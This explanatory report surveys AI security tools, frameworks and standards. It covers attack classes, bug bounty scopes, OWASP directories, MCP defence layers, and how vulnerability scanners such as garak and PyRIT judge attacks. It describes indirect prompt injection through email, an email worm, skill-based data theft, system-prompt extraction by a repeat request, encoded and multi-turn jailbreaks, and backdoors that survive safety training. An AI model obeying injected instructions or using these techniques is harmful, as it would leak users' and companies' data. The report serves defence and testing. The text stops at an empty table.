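# Tools, frameworks and standards for securing AI systems

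## What AI security protects and what can go wrong

AI security protects AI models, their data and the applications that run on them against deliberate attack. It is part of cybersecurity, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats it that way. Attackers may want the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, which a competitor could copy. They may instead want the private documents that an application can open, or control over what the application does next.

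A model is harder to secure than ordinary software in one respect, because its behaviour comes from patterns in training data that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

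### Security, safety and cyber defence

AI safety, in its narrow sense, concerns harm that occurs without an attacker, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot with gaps in its training data. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent and illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. If noise garbles a character, Bob computes a different number from the text he receives and spots the error. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's change, Alice needs to send a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

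An average failure rate is a fair guide to accidents but a poor guide to attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that a fault occurring by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it.

Using AI to defend ordinary computer systems is also a separate subject. Google's CodeMender, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, finds and repairs flaws in conventional code, so it belongs to cyber defence. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile makes the same separation, with one area for securing AI systems, another for AI-enabled defence and a third for thwarting AI-enabled attacks. NIST shows these areas as overlapping, which is reasonable because a model that filters out attacks is itself a target. Around 2016, for example,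 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

The boundary between security and safety is less clear, and jailbreaks are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, which its developer had trained it to refuse. Lin and colleagues class this as a security problem because the user acted on purpose, but they note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use as a safety matter. Qi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each field tries to protect. Safety researchers look at harm in the outside world, and some critics dismiss jailbreaks because the resulting instructions are too naive to help anyone. Security researchers see refusal as a property the system was supposed to have, so an attacker who defeats it has breached security even if the instructions are useless.

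Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws have to settle the matter in practice, and they settle it differently:

- OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty alongside its security bounty. The safety programme accepts cases where a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, and excludes jailbreaks. Yet OpenAI also runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biosafety restrictions.
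- Google excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections from its AI bounty but pays for attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive data or extract model parameters, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The line seems to follow the consequence more than the technique. Complaints about content go through product feedback, which, Kotsovinos and Flynn explain, records the context that safety teams need for retraining.

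NIST is also inconsistent. Its taxonomy lists circumventing restrictions as an attacker's goal, but its planned guidance on AI incidents may put misuse in a separate part, next to malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is most workable to treat a jailbreak as a security failure, and also as a safety failure if the resulting text helps someone do harm.

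### A company assistant and its points of attack

A company's engineers might build an AI assistant for its staff by downloading a model from a public repository, fine-tuning it (training it further) on old customer correspondence, and connecting it to the company's email. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that calls tools and takes actions over several steps to finish a task. It can search the customer database and send messages. An employee might then teach it to process expense claims by installing a skill from the internet. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task.

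An attacker can reach this assistant in at least six places.

| Point of attack | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|
| Training data | Send the company emails that end up in the fine-tuning set and teach the model a bad habit |
| Model file | Publish a model with a hidden trigger, or a file that runs code when someone loads it |
| Prompt | Type a request that gets round the assistant's restrictions |
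| Retrieved text | Send an email that contains instructions for the assistant |
| Tools | Publish a skill that copies customer records to an outside server |
| Outputs | Induce the assistant to write a link or command that another program then acts on |

### The main classes of attack

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data to change how a model behaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can also poison a dataset by buying some of those domains and changing what later downloaders receive.

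In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model directly. For example, they might publish a free model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, a flaw known as a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is free of backdoors.

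In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without interfering with the model's training. For example, small changes to the image of a stop sign can make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Similarly, a scammer could reword a fraudulent invoice until the company's spam filter lets it through.

Privacy attacks extract information that the model's owner meant to keep private. In membership inference, an attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. The simplest version of the attack works because training reduces a model's error on its training examples. The attacker measures the model's error on the target record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold,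 typically the average error on training examples. Language models can also reproduce training text directly. Given the opening words of a message from the training data, a model may continue with someone's real phone number.

In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the replies to work out its design or parameters, or to build a substitute that performs about as well. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. Attackers often steal a model to prepare for other attacks, because having the parameters lets them develop stronger attacks in private. The assistant is at a disadvantage here because anyone can download the model it is based on.

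Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to repeat every sentence in the conversation so far and receive the confidential standing instructions that its developers wrote. A small set of fixed requests like this recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. A jailbreak is a direct attack that tries to get around the model's restrictions.

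In indirect prompt injection, malicious instructions arrive in data the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. For example, an outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for the assistant to forward certain messages to an address outside the company. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instructions and forwards the messages. The email could also include instructions to send copies of itself to everyone in the contact list, making it a worm.

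Supply-chain compromise means attacking something the company takes from others, such as a dataset, a model, a software library or a skill. The term describes how an attack reaches the company, so it overlaps with the other classes. A backdoored model from an outside source, for example, is both model poisoning and a supply-chain attack. The company has to deal with two kinds of attack through the expenses skill. The skill could contain written instructions for the assistant to leak data, which is a form of prompt injection, or code that leaks the data itself, which is ordinary malware. NIST's taxonomy leaves such malware to conventional cybersecurity because it exploits nothing specific to machine learning.

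### How the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks

The vocabulary above largely follows the NIST document, AI 100-2 E2025. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They then sort attacks along several dimensions.

The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, prompt injection and most privacy attacks happen after deployment. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity) or obtain restricted information, including the model's parameters (privacy). For generative systems, it adds misuse enablement, the goal behind jailbreaks.

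Access means what the attacker can interact with. For generative AI, this may be the training data, the model, the query box, or an outside resource that the model will read. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker has downloaded the model that the assistant was fine-tuned from but has never seen the fine-tuned version.

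The email that makes the assistant forward messages is thus a deployment-stage attack on privacy, carried out through control of a resource, and it may need no inside knowledge. A different hidden instruction could attack availability by ordering the assistant to begin a long, pointless task, or integrity by ordering it to falsify the summary. The access dimension is probably the most useful to a defender because it shows where a safeguard has to go. Vetting the training data, for example, does not stop a malicious email that arrives after training.

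The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a separate index for those attacks. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which MeriTalk notes is the Trump administration's name for the same technology.

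### Tools, frameworks and standards

A tool is software that tests, filters, inspects, records or restricts an AI system. One example is Garak, an open-source program that helps developers find weaknesses in models, which Vassilev and colleagues call a tool. In the same paragraph, they describe AgentDojo, which measures how easily prompt injection hijacks an agent, as an "evaluation framework", although it is also software. Programmers often use "framework" for code that other people build on, which causes much of the confusion between the two terms.

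In security management, a framework is an organised document that lists threats, risks or controls. A control is a safeguard that an organisation can put in place and check. Any company or association can issue a framework. Examples include Google's Secure AI Framework and the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. A standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted under its consensus and voting rules. ETSI's requirements for AI systems are a standard because they were formally adopted in this way, though their text alone could easily be mistaken for a framework. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, not a standard, despite the word "Standards" in NIST's name. ETSI cites a tool (Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails), Google's framework and the standard ISO/IEC 27001 in a single list of references without distinguishing between the three types.

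### Reading a detector's error rates

Many tools sort items into harmful and harmless, and two rates measure how well they do it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that a tool flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose the company installs a detector, a classifier that labels text as an injection or as harmless. The assistant reads 10,000 emails in a day, and 10 of them contain injections.

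| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless emails | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

The TPR is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the FPR is 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. Even with these good rates, only 9 of the day's 109 alerts are real, about one in twelve, because harmless emails far outnumber malicious ones. Making the detector more sensitive might catch the tenth injection, but would also cause more false alarms. A TPR therefore means little without its FPR, and testers often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%.

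An attacker can also try again. If each version of a malicious email had an independent 10% chance of evading the detector, sending ten versions would give the attacker a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

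## Ways of classifying AI security tools

Product names are a poor guide to what AI security tools do. *Emerging GenAI Security Solutions* (Torkura, 2024) reproduces OWASP's definitions of "LLM firewall" and "LLM guardrails" (LLM stands for large language model). By these definitions, both products look for hostile inputs and enforce rules about what the model may say, so a buyer could hardly choose between them. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist who helps maintain a catalogue of such products, finds that vendors often name a product for what they hope it will do.

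AI security tools are better classified by six properties: the stage of a system's life at which they work, the threats they cover, their function (preventing attacks, detecting them or helping people respond), their place in the system, the object they inspect, and the licence under which a company can use them.

### The six axes

Knowing a tool's life-cycle stage helps a company decide when to use it and which team should run it. Before releasing its email assistant, the company might run a vulnerability scanner, which sends many attack prompts to a model or application and scores the replies. It would need a different tool to stop a malicious email that arrives after release. However, the stage marks only a tool's main use, and a scanner can be useful after release too. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide that includes reviews of open-source tools, advises developers to repeat attack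 tests regularly because attacks change.

Sorting by threat shows which attacks a company has no tool against. OWASP tags products with codes from its Top 10 lists of risks, but the numbering changes between editions. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, an older listing of products, tags Fickling as LLM03:23. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, checks model files for hidden code. LLM03 meant training data poisoning in the 2023 list and supply-chain risk in the 2025 list, and the later meaning fits Fickling much better.

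A tool's function determines how much work it leaves for people, since a tool can block attacks on its own but somebody has to read the alerts it raises. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to organising security work, names six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Detect" causes confusion. OWASP marks the scanner garak as providing detection but not prevention, yet garak finds weaknesses during a test, which in NIST's terms is identifying risks. It does not watch for attacks on a live system, so a company that relied on it for detection would leave its AI assistant unmonitored.

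A tool's place in the system determines who can install it and what data it can inspect. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot examine the model's parameters, but it can filter the messages going in and out. A filter on the chat box alone would miss a malicious email that the assistant fetches by another route. Place also matters in testing. OWASP tells testers to send attacks through the application's interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes any filters in between.

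A security tool may inspect a prompt, a model file, the description of an agent's tool, or an action an agent is about to take. What it inspects limits what it can find. For example, a prompt filter might catch malicious instructions in the expenses skill, but it would not examine the skill's code. Zeltser advises buyers to check first which asset a product protects, because vendors often market products as protecting AI when they use AI to protect traditional systems.

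The licence affects cost and control. With open-source software, a company can read and change the code and can often run it on its own machines, which keeps customer emails away from a vendor. Some products mix licences. When OWASP reviewed the testing tool promptfoo in 2024, the main code had the permissive MIT licence, but the folder for red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) was proprietary.

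### Where products cluster

*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, combines two of these axes in a grid. The columns are NIST's six functions, and the rows are eight classes of asset, including the model, the training data, and the identities and credentials that agents use. Zeltser and Yu write on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that the grid leaves out products that use AI for cyber defence, which belong in Yu's earlier Cyber Defense Matrix.

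Zeltser reports that the accompanying catalogue lists 239 products, of which only 16 fit a single cell of the grid. Almost half of all the products cover the most crowded cell, which is protecting the data that a running system handles, such as prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory. More than a quarter of the 48 cells are empty.

Only nine products cover any kind of response to an attack, and two cover recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched for such products and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Zeltser thinks there are few because response and recovery depend more on people than on technology. If the company's assistant leaks customer messages, staff will probably have to contain the damage with their own procedures and ordinary security tools.

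These figures show what vendors offer, not how well it works. The catalogue's maintainers use AI to check vendors' claims against public sources, which can reveal that a feature doesn't exist but not that it works poorly.

### OWASP's landscapes and directory

OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, an online directory, groups AI security tools by life-cycle stage. It had the following entries on 17 November 2026.

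| Stage | Typical security work | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and plan | Predicting threats, planning access | 45 |
| Augment and fine-tune data | Finding sensitive or tampered data | 27 |
| Develop and experiment | Checking code and components | 55 |
| Test and evaluate | Attacking the system to find weaknesses | 110 |
| Release | Verifying the supply chain, signing models | 23 |
| Deploy | Securing settings and network access | 59 |
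| Operate | Blocking attacks on the running system | 85 |
| Monitor | Watching behaviour and raising alerts | 93 |
| Govern | Managing risk, compliance and audits | 71 |

The stage counts add up to 568, but the directory has only 278 entries (238 commercial and 40 open-source), so the average entry has about two stage labels. The older listing put Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Cloud AI-SPM in seven stages and garak in one. Filtering the directory by stage narrows a search less than a buyer might expect, because broad platforms appear under almost every stage.

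The directory also labels entries by landscape, with 145 for generative AI, 84 for agents and 39 for red teaming. These add up to 268, ten short of the total. The page gives no reason for the difference, but either at least ten entries have no landscape label or the directory counts some entries as both commercial and open-source. All these counts were the same in June 2026, so the directory had probably changed little in five months.

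The three labels correspond to three documents that OWASP published in 2026:

- OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) came out on 17 March. It matches products to life-cycle stages and to the Top 10 risks for language-model applications.
- OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) came out the same day and does this for agents, using a separate OWASP guide to agentic threats.
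- OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) followed on 9 April and was the first edition devoted to red teaming.

*Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026) explains why agents got their own document. An outside tool can pass inspection and later change its behaviour while its interface stays the same, so a scan before deployment would miss the problem. Agents also carry memory from one session to the next and pass instructions to other agents. Modalavalasa works for Straiker, which sells protection for agents while they run and so benefits from this argument, but the point about changing tools is sound.

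Two of the labels, generative AI and agents, describe kinds of system, while the third, red teaming, describes something people do to a system, so a scanner that attacks agents could reasonably be labelled either "agents" or "red teaming".

OWASP's *Solutions Landscape*, a taxonomy of red teaming, lists capabilities by life-cycle stage under three headings: red teaming (attack), blue teaming (defence) and purple teaming (attackers and defenders working together). It covers the capabilities an organisation needs, and companion guides cover the products that provide them. A company can therefore write down its requirements before it looks at what vendors offer.

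The directory is better for finding candidates than for choosing between them. Vendors can submit their own entries, so the number of entries partly reflects which companies applied. OWASP reviews submissions for accuracy and rejects descriptions that mention competitors, but it does not report testing the products. The directory states that it is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Vendors also sponsor the project. OWASP (2026) named Straiker among its new sponsors in March, and Straiker appears in all three landscapes, though this does not show that it was listed because of its sponsorship.

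Not every entry is a separate product, or even a tool. Veza, which manages access permissions, has one entry for seeing who has access and another for handling requests. CalypsoAI was still listed under its own name in November, although OWASP had reported its acquisition by F5 in March. The older listing lists MITRE ATLAS, a framework, as an open-source solution. OWASP describes the generative AI and agentic landscapes as quarterly, but at the start of December its *Resources Library* had no edition of any of the three after the second quarter of 2026.

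### Where a defence should go

Many agents reach outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Several parties control such a system, so it isn't obvious who should stop a given attack. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sort 49 attacks by the place where a defence belongs. They divide the system into six layers:

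- The model provider trains the model and its refusals.
- The host application contains the model and decides whether to carry out its requests. The company's assistant is a host.
- The client software turns those requests into messages to servers and interprets the answers.
- The server runs the tool.
- The transport layer carries messages over the network.
- The registry and supply chain distribute tools and their updates.

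Each attack has a primary defence layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough authority and information to prevent it. A secondary layer limits the damage if the primary layer fails. In a "rug pull", for example, a tool behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. Suppose a company downloads an expenses tool from a registry. The registry can check the tool's description and declared interface, but the tool will pass if it is still harmless. The host application is the secondary layer, because it can detect when the tool starts copying customer records.

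Rostamzadeh and colleagues also sort 13 defences into four types.

| Type | How it works | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Reads settings and tool descriptions before anything runs | MCP-Scan, MCPScan.ai, Cisco MCP Scanner, MCP-Shield, MCP-Guard |
| Runtime | Watches or restricts interactions with tools | MCIP-Guardian, AegisMCP, MCP-Defender, MCP-Guard, AIM-Guard-MCP |
| Isolation | Stands between agents and tools and limits access | MCP-Gateway, ToolHive, MCP Guardian, MCP-Guard |
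| Decision-level | Examines or alters how the model chooses a tool and its inputs | MindGuard, AIM-Guard-MCP |

MCP-Guard belongs to three types because it is a proxy, a program that all traffic between the model and its tools passes through. It first compares the traffic with known attack patterns. A trained classifier then checks for subtler attacks, and a language model decides the uncertain cases.

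The study's main conclusion is that developers have put defences where tools are easiest to inspect and have neglected the host application, the network and the supply chain. Only two of the 13 security tools protect the model's choice of tool. At the transport layer, ten cover no attacks and the best, MCP-Gateway, covers 50%. At the host layer, the best security tool covers 38%.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues based these percentages on the tools' designs and did not run the tools. They counted an attack as covered if a tool was in a position to detect, block or limit it. Their results also conflict in places, which makes the scores of individual tools unreliable. They call the supply chain under-defended but credit ToolHive with covering 100% of the attacks at that layer and MCP-Scan with 83%. Yet their attack-by-attack table gives ToolHive no credit against tool poisoning, a supply-chain attack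 in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions.

The finding about the transport layer is better supported, since the detailed table also shows little coverage there and none against poisoned messages between agents. But the study considered only defences built for MCP. Ordinary encryption and authentication already help against interception of network traffic, so the practical gap may be smaller than the figures suggest.

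### Three tools on six axes

Garak and Fickling are fairly easy to classify. Straiker, a commercial platform, is harder because it combines several products. The table draws on OWASP's listings and reviews and on Straiker's own description of its platform.

| Axis | Garak | Fickling | Straiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stage | Test and evaluate | Develop and experiment | Test and evaluate, operate, monitor |
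| Threat covered | Mainly direct prompt injection | Hidden code in model files | Six of the 2023 Top 10 risks, including prompt injection |
| Function | Identify | Identify, and protect if the company rejects files that fail | Identify, protect and detect |
| Place in the system | Outside, sending prompts as a user would | Between downloading a model and loading it | Outside during tests, around the agent in operation |
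| Object inspected | Replies to attack prompts | Model files in pickle, a Python format that can run code on loading | Agents' behaviour and tool calls |
| Licence | Open-source (Apache 2.0) | Open-source | Commercial |

According to Modalavalasa, one part of Straiker lists a company's agents and the tools they use, another attacks them, and a third blocks unsafe actions. A buyer would need to judge each part separately, because strong results for one are weak evidence of how well another works. The attacking part should find real weaknesses, while the blocking part needs a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate.

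### Four practical groups

Most of the open-source tools that a developer might use to protect the assistant fall into four groups:

- scanners that attack a model or application to find weaknesses
- runtime defences, including guardrails, which are checks around a running model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions
- checks on model files and records of where they came from
- scanners for the tools and skills that agents use

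This grouping defines the first two groups by function and stage, and the other two by the object inspected. Tools in the same group do similar jobs, so testers can compare them directly. Some tools still belong in two groups. MCP-Guard, for instance, both scans for malicious tool descriptions and filters live traffic.

The four groups leave out a good part of the market. Discovery products find the AI systems and agents that a company's staff are using. Posture-management products check whether the company has configured its AI services securely. Aqua Security's vendor article *Navigating the OWASP LLM and GenAI Security Landscape* gives the example of checking settings on OpenAI and Amazon services. The groups also leave out governance software, most tools for preparing training data, and products that manage agents' accounts and permissions. A company whose staff install their own agents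 may need a discovery product first, because it cannot test or protect an agent it does not know about.

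## Scanners that attack a model to find weaknesses

Testers can write attacks against the company's email assistant by hand, but a vulnerability scanner can send thousands automatically. The scanner's evaluator determines whether each attack worked, so the results depend on it as much as on the attacks.

### The five steps of a scan

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners and found the same basic design in all of them. A scan goes as follows:

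1. The tester chooses the attacks. In garak, each attack comes as a "probe", and version 0.18.0 has more than 190 of them.
2. The scanner produces the prompts, either from a stored list or by asking another language model to write them. It may then disguise them, for example by translating or encoding the text.
3. The scanner sends the prompts to the target, which can be a bare model or a whole application. By default garak collects five replies to each prompt, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time.
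4. The evaluator labels each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker.
5. The scanner adds up the labels and reports a rate for each kind of attack.

To test whether encoded text gets past an assistant's restrictions, a scanner can encode an abusive sentence in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, and prompt the assistant to decode it. A simple evaluator then searches each reply for the original sentence. If the sentence appears in 30 of 100 replies, the scanner reports a 30% success rate.

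The names of the parts vary between tools. An evaluator is a "scorer" in PyRIT and a "detector" in garak. The "evaluator" in garak is a different part, which only converts a detector's score into a pass or a fail. By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a successful attack, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*.

### How four scanners differ

Nvidia supports garak, and Microsoft develops PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Promptfoo and Giskard are other widely used scanners. The four scanners differ mainly in who writes the attacks, whether an attack can continue over several messages (a multi-turn attack), and how the evaluator works.

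| Scanner | Source of the prompts | Length of attacks | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly stored; a model writes some | Mostly one message; some multi-turn | Mostly fixed rules; some models |
| PyRIT | Stored prompts or an attacker model | Both | Mostly language models; rules also possible |
| promptfoo | Plugins generate them from a configuration file | Both | Automated grading, often by a model |
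| Giskard | Stored prompts or an attacker model | One message in the 2024 library; multi-turn in Giskard Hub | Fixed rules or models |

A garak user can start a broad scan with one command. Garak's stored prompts make scans easy to repeat, although a developer could train a model to refuse those prompts. Newer probes adapt to the target. One multi-turn probe, GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), gives an attacker model up to five turns to reach each goal. At every turn, the attacker writes an observation about the last reply, an assessment of its progress, a strategy and the next message. The target receives only the message. Standard scans don't include GOAT because it is off by default.

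Microsoft divides PyRIT into datasets, attacks, converters that alter prompts, targets and scorers, which a tester can combine freely. A target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account. To test for indirect prompt injection, a tester can plant the attack there for the model to read later. This is close to what the company needs for testing malicious emails.

In a PyRIT multi-turn attack, the scorer also determines when the attack stops, because a "true" label ends it immediately (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). If the label is wrong, PyRIT records a success that didn't happen and never sends the later messages that might have produced a real one.

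Promptfoo users describe their tests in a configuration file. Plugins then generate the attacks, and promptfoo grades the replies, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). Promptfoo also offers multi-turn strategies such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request.

Giskard tailors its attacks to an application. The tester describes the application in ordinary language, and for most model-written attacks, the attacker model and the evaluator also use a list of safety requirements, sometimes written by a second model. Brokman and colleagues tested the open-source library in 2024, when it had nine pairs of attacks and evaluators. Giskard Hub, the company's enterprise platform, gained multi-turn attacks that adapt when an agent resists, according to Giskard's release notes for version 2.0.0 (2025).

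### Older libraries for image and tabular models

Researchers automated attacks on machine-learning models well before chatbots became common. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2020. ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and membership inference, mainly against models that classify images or tabular data. CleverHans and Foolbox are older libraries that focus on evasion.

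One classic evasion attack in these libraries, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single formula:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attack changes each pixel's brightness by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error, which may be enough to change the label the model predicts.

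ART was still receiving new releases in 2025, while CleverHans has changed little since version 4.0 in 2021. ART remains useful for a spam filter or a fraud model, but it's a poor fit for the company's assistant. It's also much easier to judge whether an attack on a classifier succeeded, because the tester can compare the model's label with the correct one and doesn't need a second model to interpret a paragraph of text.

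### Attack success rate and evaluator disagreement

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as a function of the evaluator E:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts that an evaluator marks as successful, where each attempt consists of a prompt and the target's reply. Replacing the evaluator can therefore change the ASR even if every prompt and reply stays the same.

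The disagreement rate D is the share of replies to which two evaluators, E₁ and E₂, give different labels:

D = (1/N) × Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

The term after the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 replies from the assistant. Evaluator A marks 40 as successful attacks and evaluator B marks 12, with 10 replies marked by both.

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
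|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| A: failure | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The ASR is 40% according to A and 12% according to B. A alone marked 30 of the 100 replies as successful attacks and B alone marked 2, so they disagree on 32 replies and D is 32%. The gap between two ASRs can't exceed D, but it can be much smaller. If A and B each marked 20 different replies, both ASRs would be 20%, yet they would disagree on 40% of the replies. Matching ASRs are therefore weak evidence that two evaluators agree on individual replies.

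D doesn't show which evaluator is right. For that, somebody has to read the replies.

### How often evaluators are wrong

Brokman and colleagues made the first hands-on comparison of these scanners. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure code, against the models Llama 3, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and checked the scanners' evaluators against those labels.

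All four scanners made notable errors. The worst was garak, whose evaluators were wrong 37% of the time when detecting successful attacks. The true error rates were probably higher for all four tools, because the researchers left out ambiguous replies, which are the hardest to judge.

Some of the mistakes came from crude rules. One Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to write unethical content. A garak rule searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful jailbreak because the reply had no colon. Model-based evaluators made different mistakes. In one test, the target refused but also gave instructions for hiding online activity. PyRIT's evaluator identified the instructions but marked the attack as failed because the reply included a refusal.

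Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable, followed by Giskard's. The order of those two is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives PyRIT error margins as low as 0.01%, while one mistake in the 120 single-message attacks labelled for PyRIT would be almost 1%. Some of the reported margins may be fractions printed as percentages.

They also concluded that garak had the most effective attacks, because it reported the highest success rates. For jailbreaks of GPT-4o, the reported success rate was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. But each scanner used its own evaluator as well as its own attacks. An evaluator that counts more responses as successful attacks would also raise the rate, so these figures can't show how much of garak's lead came from its attacks.

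PyRIT's developers have since tested their own evaluators. Song recalls that early versions searched replies for words such as "Sorry". The team later switched to language models, which had trouble judging off-topic replies and harmful content accompanied by disclaimers. In an example from Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, a plain refusal to help build a bomb received a high harm score because it mentioned building a bomb.

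Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares ten evaluator configurations with human labels and gives details of the top five, ranked by a score that combines precision and recall. The accuracy of these five ranges from 74% to 83%. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and recall (the true-positive rate) is the share of real successes that are reported. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of reported successes to real ones, so it shows how far an evaluator overcounts or undercounts.

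| PyRIT evaluator, using GPT-4o | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts any reply that is not a refusal | 83% | 76% | 96% | 126 |
| Asks whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal | 81% | 89% | 70% | 79 |

So two evaluators with nearly the same accuracy produce very different totals on the same replies. The exact ratios depend on how common successful attacks are in Microsoft's test set, so they are unreliable for correcting another scan.

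### What happened when researchers replaced garak's evaluators

Erez and colleagues studied the effect of the evaluator on a much larger scale. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They scanned each model three times, for a total of about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. That total is a little uncertain, because the paper also gives a limit of 1,800 replies per scan, which would allow only 16,200 across the nine scans. The settings they used make replies nearly identical across scans of the same model, so the repeat scans add less evidence than new prompts would have.

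In the first phase, garak's default evaluators and a language model, Grok-4.1, judged the same replies. Garak uses fixed rules for 82% of its evaluators. The researchers treated disagreement above 5% as a warning sign. Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed more often than that in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in a category called Continuation to 97% in Misleading, where the prompts contain false claims that the model should challenge.

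The count of 22 may be slightly too high. In a category that tries to make the model print strings used to test spam and virus scanners, garak's evaluators matched the study's reference labels on every reply and Grok matched them on 97.8%. If those figures cover the same replies as the first phase, garak's evaluators and Grok disagreed on only 2.2% of replies in that category, and on at most 1.7% in a second category, Snowball. Removing both categories would still leave disagreement across most of the scanner.

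In the second phase, GPT-5.2 acted as a verifier, judging the replies without access to the earlier labels. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with its answers. Across the 22 categories, garak's evaluators averaged 72%, and Grok, which replaced them, averaged 89%.

| Attack category | garak's evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
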